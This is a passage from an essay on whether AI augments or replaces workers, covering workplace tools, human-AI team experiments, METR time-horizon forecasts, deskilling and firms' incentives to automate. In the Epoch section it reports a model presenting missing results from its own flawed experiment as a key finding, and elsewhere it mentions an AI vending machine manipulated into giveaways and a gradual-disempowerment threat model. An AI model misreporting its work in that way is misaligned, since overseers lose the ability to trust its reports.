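Calling this category unambiguous is also somewhat circular, because a technology belongs in it only if people end up doing the new tasks. That was a reasonable expectation with earlier technologies, but Korinek and Suh's argument about new jobs implies that a capable AI system might do a new task from the start. Examining a new AI tool is therefore not enough to place it in the fifth category.

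### An electrician's assistant and a patent search tool

The real products that Acemoglu and colleagues offer as examples show the difficulty. Schneider Electric, which sells electrical equipment and services, developed an assistant for electricians and engineers. A worker enters a description and pictures of faulty hardware. The software compares them with a database of earlier problems, suggests a likely fix, and guides the worker through it step by step. It also drafts maintenance reports. Previously, engineers with graduate degrees read the sensor data and help requests from a factory, wrote the recommendations, and translated them into the client's language. The average time to complete a report has reportedly halved.

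That figure measures speed at an existing task. If the tool did nothing else, it would count as labor-augmenting or partly automating, with an ambiguous effect on wages. If reports take half as long, Schneider needs fewer hours of report-writing unless its customers order at least twice as many reports. Acemoglu and colleagues class the tool as pro-worker mainly because they expect engineers and electricians to take on assignments that used to be too hard for them. They have no data on wages. They expect demand for these workers to rise, but note that the tool could also increase the number of people able to do the job.

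They are more hesitant about the other tool. In 2021 the US Patent and Trademark Office began adding AI to the software that examiners use to look for "prior art", earlier inventions that might show an application isn't new. Examiners had relied on keyword searches and could spend a whole day sifting through thousands of documents. Now an examiner who has found one relevant document can use a feature named More Like This to find others that describe similar ideas in different words. Results arrive in seconds instead of hours. By June 2024 almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the AI search features.

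Acemoglu and colleagues' "tentative" answer is that the tool is pro-worker. If examiners use the time it saves for deeper comparisons that weren't feasible before, their judgment becomes more valuable. If they only process the same applications faster, the tool may just save labor. The essay gives no figures for examiners' pay or for how many the office hires, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

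The best-measured example is a modest chatbot for food couriers in China. Couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, which puts those with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 a delivery platform added the chatbot, which turns speech into text and text into speech. The gap in customer reviews closed, and the couriers with impaired hearing went on to outperform the others, as would be expected given their longer hours and greater experience. The software took over a trivial task that had kept these couriers from using their real skills. But this result also concerns performance, and the essay doesn't report earnings.

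How an employer uses a tool can matter more than what the tool does. A start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest built an assistant for cleaners, many of whom have disabilities. It explains how to remove a grease stain, shows a video, and checks by camera whether the job is finished. Amazon manages its Flex delivery drivers with an app. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology in the two tools is not very different, but they call only the cleaners' assistant potentially pro-worker, because it supports workers' autonomy while the drivers' app enforces central control. They don't know whether employers will eventually use the assistant to control cleaners in the same way. Johnson told MIT Sloan that the outcome depends on what a company's leaders want to do with AI.

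### What demand does to the classification

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that a technology's effect on workers is a property of the economy, not of the tool. Fertilizer, for example, doesn't take over any of a farmer's tasks, and it increases what each farm produces. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms end up needing fewer workers. If fertilizer raised output per worker by 30 percent and people bought only 5 percent more food, farms would need about 19 percent fewer workers.

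Cash machines took over handing out money, but the number of US bank tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread, according to data collected by James Bessen and summarized in the Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). One reason is that branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

Teller employment fell later, by nearly 30 percent since 2010 according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. Tadepalli follows Oks's *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) in attributing the decline to mobile banking, which reduced the need for branches. He adds that nobody designed the iPhone to imitate a teller, and that it would have met the definition of a pro-worker technology.

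The iPhone is a weaker example than fertilizer, because a banking app that accepts a deposit takes over something tellers used to do, even if the customer operates the app. Still, Tadepalli is right that nobody could have predicted what would happen to tellers by examining a cash machine. He concludes that a government agency awarding grants or prizes for pro-worker AI would have no way to certify that a tool deserved one. He would rather focus on redistributing the gains.

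Acemoglu and colleagues already grant much of this. They class three of their five kinds as ambiguous, and say that most real technologies combine several kinds and that few create only winners or only losers. Tadepalli acknowledges that they understand the problem, but complains that their rhetoric doesn't reflect this. Gonçalves makes a harsher version of the complaint in his 2025 paper *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. He writes that one could call the operator of a nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented only by overlooking the several workers whose livelihoods the frame destroyed.

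The two main objections each concern one of the two conditions for valuable expertise. Gans worries that a skill may not stay scarce, and Tadepalli that people may stop needing the activity that uses it. A tool's design can't guarantee either condition. For example, even a bank's best tellers have little leverage if customers stop visiting.

But Tadepalli's examples are mostly about how many workers an industry needs, and workers' leverage also depends on how easily their employer can replace them. Two airlines could have the same planes and the same passengers, but one buys the Automator and the other buys the Assistant. If their technicians walk out, the first airline can hire almost anyone who can use a screwdriver, while the second has to find people with training. Demand is the same for both airlines, so the difference in leverage must come from the tools.

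The distinction between extending and replacing skill is therefore useful for comparing tools in a particular workplace, preferably after people have used them for a while. One could check whether the employer has shortened its training, lowered its hiring requirements, or let pay fall relative to similar occupations. But developers can't use the distinction to label a product before selling it, and it doesn't predict employment.

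Governments may not need such a label to encourage new work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories to produce war supplies. The MIT Stone Center reports that in 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that got these plants than in similar counties. There was no such difference in 1940. The effect is small, but the government achieved it by creating demand, without deciding which machines were good for workers.

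### Designing tools that need a person

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine advise developers to divide up the work of an agent. An agent needs goals, an awareness of its situation, a plan, and the means to carry the plan out. A "unitary agent" combines all four in one system. Drago and Laine would prefer AI systems that supply some of them and leave the rest to people or separate systems.

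In a factory, for example, a unitary agent might detect that a pump is vibrating, decide to replace it, order the part and schedule the shutdown. In a divided design, one program would flag the vibration, another would estimate the risk of waiting, and an engineer would decide whether to stop the line or finish an important order first. Drago and Laine also want more work on kinds of AI that aren't agents, such as advisers and systems for retrieving information.

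One reason divided systems could compete with agents is that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten. An engineer may know that a certain customer will forgive a late delivery, or that the spare pump has never worked properly.

Acemoglu and colleagues make the second argument, which is about reliability. An automatic system has to be nearly flawless because nobody is checking it. They mention an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. An AI adviser can make mistakes and still be useful, as long as its user has the expertise to notice them.

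Both arguments weaken as AI improves, especially the second. In 2025 Drago and Laine could point to the success of Cursor, a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge, but agents have since become much better at long programming tasks. Drago and Laine had conceded that agents might be more competitive than divided systems in the long run.

They suggest that people might then stay in charge as a chief executive does, even though someone else in the company is better at each part of the chief executive's job. The comparison shows that a person can direct more capable subordinates, but not that production would suffer without that person. If deputies could make every decision at least as well, the chief executive would still have authority, but the company could do without the chief executive.

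Finally, they advise speeding up the exchange between people and machines. Suppose an AI system drafts a repair plan in one minute and an engineer takes nine minutes to read, correct and approve it. Making the AI ten times faster reduces the total from ten minutes to 9.1, while removing the engineer reduces it to one. As the AI gets faster, the engineer accounts for a larger share of the delay. Cutting the engineer's part to three minutes would save far more time than a faster AI could, and would weaken the case for removing the engineer.

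Better interfaces are the most immediate way to do this, and Drago and Laine complain that developers put more effort into agents than into making tools pleasant to use. They also propose augmented reality, which could show a technician the relevant readings beside the machine. More speculatively, they propose brain-computer interfaces, which pick up brain signals so that a person could respond to an AI system without typing or speaking. They want these to be noninvasive because few people would have surgery for their job. They acknowledge that the devices could help an authoritarian government read people's minds, but are counting on privacy technology and good laws to prevent it.

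Of the nine minutes, a faster connection can shorten only the time spent reading and typing. If the engineer needs six minutes to understand the plan, those six minutes remain. The employer could still save them by leaving the engineer out, but would then miss any mistakes the engineer would have caught.

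## How much people still add to AI systems

Having an engineer spend nine minutes on an AI system's repair plan is worth the delay only if the engineer improves the plan. Most studies of AI at work don't test whether people improve on what the AI does alone, because they compare people with AI to people without it. That comparison helps a worker decide whether to use the tool, but an employer deciding whether to keep the worker needs to compare the person with AI to the AI alone.

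Suppose an analyst gets 70 of 100 cases right, an AI system gets 80, and the analyst using the system gets 76. The system has improved the analyst's work by six cases, so its seller can truthfully advertise it as augmentation. But the employer would get four more cases right by removing the analyst and using the system alone. If the analyst and the system together got 85, removing the analyst would mean five fewer correct cases, and the employer would have to weigh that loss against the salary saved.

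In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much collaboration with AI their tasks would need. In 45 percent of the occupations, the level workers most often wanted was the middle of a five-point scale, defined as an equal partnership that outperforms either side alone. These are workers' opinions, and the survey didn't test whether such partnerships would outperform the AI alone.

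### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments dating from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

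The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. If that is right, progress in AI will keep moving tasks from the group where people improve the result to the group where they make it worse.

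The review found losses mainly in decision-making tasks, and more promising results when people and AI created something, such as a text or an image. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and most of the experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's.

Later medical trials are more useful because several of them also tested the AI alone:

- Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.
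- In a 2025 trial with 92 physicians, Goh and colleagues tested decisions about treatment and care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. They scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, but the margin of error ran from 9 points lower to 7 points higher.
- Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever source they liked.

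In the first trial, many physicians had the right answer on the screen but didn't adopt it. In the third, people often left out details the model needed or overlooked its correct suggestion. Better interfaces and training might fix much of this, so the trials don't prove that people have nothing to add. The trials also used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts.

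Even a successful combination of people and AI may need fewer people. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that using AI also cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44 percent. The trial had no group in which AI read every scan alone, so it can't show what the remaining radiologists contributed.

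Outside medicine, studies often don't compare people using AI with AI alone. In a study of 991 people, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that an AI assistant made forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a much weaker assistant did. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools are now badly out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to measure productivity without relying on workers' impressions.

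METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with much newer models. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training an AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This comparison shows how much a better model helps a researcher, but not how far the model would have got alone.

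People and AI sometimes do better together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite a study of people and AI assessing the quality of medical evidence. For systematic reviews, the two together were 89 to 96 percent accurate, better than either alone. One would expect this if people and AI make different mistakes and someone can tell whose answer to use.

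### What happened in chess

Chess is the best-known and longest-running example of such a partnership. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines calculated for both of them, which removed one of Kasparov's main advantages.

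In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, people with computers beat even the strongest machines. Hydra, a specialized chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. They were very good at working with chess programs and pushed them to look deeper into the positions that needed it.

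Human-computer teams still seemed to be ahead in 2014, when Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that they had won 53 games in a freestyle chess tournament and programs alone had won 42. These counts are weak evidence without the number of entrants of each kind. The programs also kept improving. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, with no human knowledge beyond the rules.

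The amateurs of 2005 could contribute because their programs had weaknesses that a person could recognize. Stronger programs have fewer weaknesses, and a person who overrules the program is now much more likely to be wrong. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to consider a move, nearly every game is a draw. If the players still added much, the better ones should win more often. The draws may also occur because perfect play leads to a draw, which would likewise leave little for a person to add.

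The partnership between people and computers in chess lasted perhaps fifteen or twenty years after a machine first beat the champion in a match. That is weak evidence of how long it will last in other work. Chess has fixed rules and a result that a computer can check, so a program can play millions of practice games and learn from each one. A company planning next year's products can't do the same, because it finds out only once, and much later, whether the plan was good.

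### Where people still add value in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning experiments. A score of 100 percent meant Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to the model. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

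The models mostly made mistakes of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. An employee who knew the purpose of the experiment or chart would have noticed the problem.

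*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a second copy of the model can't yet replace the human reviewer. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

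These tests come from a single organization with unusually expert employees, and many employers would accept lower-quality work. An output that meets 82 percent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest, but that need may disappear once an output meets all of them. Epoch has already dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

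METR found a similar weakness in judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's employees didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests of AI capabilities useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding or math problems with automatic feedback. It is much harder to train a model to choose research directions this way, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was right.

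Results from freelance work are less encouraging about what people add. The freelancing company Upwork tested agents on simple jobs, and People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that the agents completed between 4 and 68 percent of the jobs alone. Expert feedback raised the completion rate, but it took substantially more time and never made the agents reliable across all the jobs. An employer could reasonably conclude that a person should do some of these jobs without an agent.

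Software projects can need much less human work when a computer can check the result. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, creator of the programming tool Bun, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer did most of the directing, with a team in support. That engineer thought the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

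Rewriting software is unusually favorable to AI because the old program shows what the new one should do, and any difference in behavior is a sign of a mistake. Designing a new product offers no such check. Still, the rewrites are compatible with Epoch's results, because a project may need its supervising engineer but not the rest of the team. In that case, a person with AI beats AI alone, but AI gives leverage to one engineer instead of ten.

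### The forecast of almost seven years

Drago and Laine based their April 2025 forecast on METR's measurements of a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. A model with an 80 percent horizon of one hour should succeed at about four in five tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model usually finishes much faster than the person would.

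*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the forecast, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The best 80 percent horizon at the time was about 15 minutes. Drago and Laine expected the 80 percent horizon to take almost seven years to reach one month and almost nine to reach one year.

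Their figures seem to count a month as 720 hours, including nights and weekends. Going from 15 minutes to 720 hours takes about 11.5 doublings, or 6.7 years at seven months each. But METR measures tasks in working time, and a working month is about 167 hours. Reaching 167 hours takes only 9.4 doublings, or about five and a half years, so the trend they used already pointed to late 2030 instead of early 2032.

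The trend then sped up. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50 percent horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

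By May, METR was running out of hard tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours, about a tenth of a working month, are unreliable with the tasks it was using. In November METR published results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot. At that pace, the time horizon at 80 percent reliability would grow from GPT-5's 25 minutes to a working month around mid-2028.

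Two reanalyses help to judge how much to trust this projection:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at four months per doubling this would move the date by only about five months.
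- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a simple extrapolation from the early progress could be too optimistic about AI.

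The forecast of almost seven years now looks much too long for the well-defined software tasks it was based on. Drago and Laine's main qualification has held up better. They expected AI to need longer to handle vague tasks that depend on a lot of context, and those are the tasks where Epoch and METR still find people ahead.

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do any eight-hour job. Its tasks are self-contained, and it compares AI with someone new to a project instead of an employee who knows the project's history. Reliability also varies by task. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who can predict which tasks belong to which group is useful even if they can't do any of them faster.

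### Losing the skill to supervise

People can also become less useful because AI keeps them from learning. Senior programmers recognize bad designs partly because they have spent years building and fixing them. If AI does that work, the next generation may never acquire the judgment that makes today's supervisors useful.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, as they learned an unfamiliar programming library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, that group averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the exercise only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

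People who had the assistant write all the code tended to score below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain ideas did much better. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey to practice math with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but students who had used it scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI than students who had practiced without it. The chatbot with hints raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

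Both experiments were short and studied learners. The best-known evidence about experienced workers comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these procedures in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study wasn't randomized, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

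Forgetting a skill does little harm if nobody needs it again, as with long division, but it is a problem when the person's remaining job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Approval from someone who can no longer recognize a mistake adds nothing, and the employer will eventually notice. Expertise can also disappear without any employer choosing that outcome, because a company that lets beginners delegate everything gains now, while the shortage of experts comes a decade later and affects every company.

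### Testing AI together with people

Most AI tests have a model do a task alone and compare its score with a person's. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this leads developers to build replacements for people, because developers work on whatever raises the score. A model that asks a sensible question when the instructions are unclear gets no credit if nobody is there to answer. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI system as accurate as possible can make its user less successful, because the user can no longer predict when it will be wrong.

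They propose testing people and AI as a team and recording three kinds of results. The first is the quality of the work and how long it takes. The second is the effect on the person, including how much they learn, whether they feel in control, and whether they trust the AI when they should. The third is how well the person and the AI communicate and recover from misunderstandings. A hospital testing a diagnostic assistant this way would count correct diagnoses, but would also check whether doctors noticed the assistant's errors and how well they performed after a month without it.

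Such tests would favor different products. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan in which AI helped people write. Non-experts came closer to the experts' standard when the AI commented on their writing, but experts did worse when it wrote the first draft, because they stuck too closely to it. A test of only the AI's writing would have missed both effects.

A developer can run an automatic test overnight, but recruiting doctors for a test takes weeks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose keeping automatic tests for basic screening, using simulated people while a product is in development, and saving real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated users probably don't get tired, emotional or biased in the ways real ones do. Simulated users also pose a problem for anyone who wants to keep people necessary, because a program that could reliably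 replace the doctor in a test might also be able to do the doctor's job.

The choice of score is a harder problem. Suppose an AI system's score rises from 60 to 90 when it works alone and from 75 to 91 when it works with a person. The team has improved by 16 points, but the person's contribution has fallen from 15 points to 1. A ranking by team score would reward this system, even though the person has become almost unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues want to know whether the team achieves something that neither member could achieve alone, and answering that requires publishing the AI-alone score as well.

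Ranking systems by how much a person adds would cause the opposite problem. A system that scored 50 alone and 80 with a person would beat one that scored 90 alone and 92 with a person, so developers could improve their ranking by making the AI worse on its own. A hospital would still buy the second system, because it diagnoses better both with and without a doctor.

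## Why competition pushes firms and developers toward replacement

People can lose leverage without anyone wanting them to. A hospital that buys the AI system with the best diagnoses wants healthier patients, its supplier wants sales, and the health ministry wants to spend less per patient. All three have reasons to prefer a system that needs fewer doctors.

### What firms gain

The simplest reason to replace workers is to save their wages, and a firm can do this without firing anyone. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports on the interviews behind Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which covered people at 58 companies that use its Claude models. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected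 to grow without adding staff, and about a third from companies that left jobs empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules.

These are a vendor's own customers, so they may not be typical. But Neely is right that a hiring freeze requires no announcement and gives nobody an occasion to object, since people the company never hired can't go on strike.

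Replacing people also makes a firm less dependent on those who remain, especially if they are organized. Suppose a machine costs $45,000 a year and a warehouse worker costs $40,000. The firm keeps the worker. If a union raises the worker's pay to $50,000, the firm saves $5,000 a year by buying the machine and no longer has to worry about a strike. Workers can therefore lose their leverage sooner by using it. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this in a 2025 study. Firms under scrutiny over labor issues invested in AI automation but not in other information technology.

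### Two firms and a dilemma

A firm can also lose customers if its rivals automate and it doesn't. Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, and each must choose whether to augment its workers or replace them. This table shows illustrative profits in millions of dollars a year, with A's profit first.

| | B augments | B replaces |
|---|---|---|
| **A augments** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A replaces** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

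If B augments, A earns 10 by augmenting and 14 by replacing. If B replaces, A earns 4 by augmenting and 7 by replacing. So whatever B does, A earns more by replacing, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both replace and earn 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had augmented.

Real firms are in this position only if several things are true:

- Replacement has to pay for a firm that does it alone, even after the cost of installing the AI and correcting its mistakes. If angry customers and botched orders cost A 6 million, its 14 becomes 8, and it should keep its workers as long as B does.
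- Customers have to switch to whichever firm is cheaper or faster. A restaurant whose guests come for the waiters may lose nothing when the place next door installs robots.
- The firms must be unable to hold each other to an agreement. Two firms that compete for decades might both hold back because each knows the other would retaliate. This is much harder with fifty firms, and competition law may forbid them to make a formal agreement.
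- Both firms have to earn less when both replace. This is the least obvious condition. If profits fall only because the firms have cut their prices, then their customers have gained, and the 7s in the table don't prove that society has lost anything.

Workers could lose their leverage even if firms faced no prisoner's dilemma. The table does not include workers' payoffs. If both firms earned 12 by replacing their workers, the firms' interests would not conflict, and both would willingly replace everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, firms would at least have a reason to welcome a law that stopped them from replacing workers.

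### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that every firm might lose because workers are also customers. Their model nearly reproduces the table. Suppose each firm saves 10 by replacing its workers, and the workers it lays off then spend 12 less on the two firms' products. The firms share the market equally, so each loses 6 in sales whenever either automates.

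Suppose two firms each earn a profit of 10, and automating saves a firm 10 but causes 12 in lost sales, split equally between them. If one firm automates alone, its profit rises to 14 and its rival's falls to 4. If both automate, each saves 10 and loses 12, which leaves it with 8. Each firm therefore earns more by automating, whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. More competition makes this worse because each firm bears less of the loss it causes. With twelve firms, each would bear only 1 of the 12. A monopolist would keep its workers, because it would bear all 12 and save only 10.

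In the full version, each task is harder to automate than the one before, so firms may automate only some of them. A firm that considers only its own profit automates a fraction (S − D/N)/k of its tasks, but the firms' combined profit is highest when each automates a fraction (S − D)/k.

- S is what the firm saves on each task it automates.
- D is the spending that all the firms together lose when one task is automated.
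- N is the number of firms.
- k measures how quickly automation gets harder.

In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their lost income. If the wage is 100, replacing a worker saves a firm 70 (S) and reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 (D). When there are very many firms, each firm's share of the lost sales (D/N) is close to zero, so they automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

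Each firm does better by automating even if it knows exactly what its rivals will do, so foresight doesn't solve the problem and a promise to hold back isn't credible. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct it.

They cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. His account fits the model's prediction, but an executive might also say this to make ordinary cost-cutting sound farsighted.

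Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the distortion survives when they let wages adjust, new firms enter, and owners spend some of their profits. Three other things limit how much the model can explain:

- It depends on where workers spend their money. People who make aircraft engines don't buy aircraft engines, so an engine maker loses almost no sales by laying them off. The model fits the consumer economy as a whole better than it fits most single industries.
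- It depends on what happens to the workers afterward. If they found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers in past layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of income.
- Cheaper AI can end the dilemma. If the saving in the two-firm example rises from 10 to 15 while lost sales stay at 12, both firms earn 13 when both automate, which is more than the 10 they started with.

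The last of these is the most worrying for workers. As long as AI is moderately expensive, firms have a selfish reason to support limits on automation. Once it is very cheap, they may have none, even though their workers lose just as much.

### What developers gain

Customers won't pay more for software than it is worth to them, and software that replaces a worker can be worth a whole salary. Suppose a call center has 100 employees who each cost $40,000 a year. An assistant that makes them 15 percent faster lets the center handle the same calls with 87 people, which saves about $520,000 a year. An agent that handles every call saves $4 million a year, so its developer could charge up to nearly eight times as much. Competition between developers may keep the price far below that limit, but investors will still notice the size of the market.

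Many developers would work on replacement even if assistants were equally profitable, because their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Any system that met OpenAI's definition of AGI could replace people at most jobs. Mechanize is more direct, saying in its launch statement (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*) that it will develop virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". In a simulated office, an agent could practice a whole job thousands of times, much as AlphaZero practiced chess.

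Early choices may also be hard to reverse. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that workers now form an enormous market for tools that would help them compete with automation. If enough of them lose their incomes, they won't be able to buy these tools, and developers will have little reason to build them. Employers would also find it hard to go back, because companies that stop training beginners eventually run short of experts.

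Drago thinks AI researchers have more say in this than they admit, because so few people can do the work. By his account, Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and reportedly raised the offer to $1.5 billion after the researcher refused. Researchers in that position could insist on building tools for people. But their leverage may be temporary too, since AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

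### Rivalry between states

A government, unlike a firm, can bind all of its country's firms at once. In a closed economy, it would be in much the same position as the monopolist, because it would have to deal with all the lost spending.

But countries trade and compete. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI will bring such rapid growth that any nation that declines to adopt it will quickly fall far behind. Suppose a country requires a person to approve every insurance claim. If foreign insurers can sell to the same customers without following the rule, domestic insurers lose business, and the country loses jobs and tax revenue. The pressure is weaker for nursing homes and primary schools, since few people would send a parent or a child abroad to save money.

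The competitive pressure to replace people with AI is probably strongest in the military. A government might accept slower growth to keep its citizens employed, but it is less likely to accept losing a war because its officers took longer to decide than the enemy's machines. Solving this problem would take an agreement between rivals, not just a national law, and each side would have to be able to check that the other was keeping it.

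*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that such pressures accumulate. In its account, people lose influence over the economy, the state and other social systems in small steps, as each institution follows the incentives it already has. This can happen without an AI system seizing power or any single breakthrough, and the paper argues that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

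The steps can reinforce each other. Suppose a bank replaces half its staff and spends some of the savings on lobbying. The government now collects less tax from wages and more from the bank, so it listens to the lobbyists and relaxes the rule that a person must approve loans. The bank then replaces more staff. Each decision is defensible, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The objection is reasonable, since mass unemployment could bring down governments, and their successors might close data centers. But this interruption could come too late to restore people's leverage if production no longer depended on them.

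### The claim that steering is futile

Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can choose between augmentation and full automation. Their argument has four steps:

- Inventions appear soon after they become possible, whoever is around to make them. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Elisha Gray's filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.
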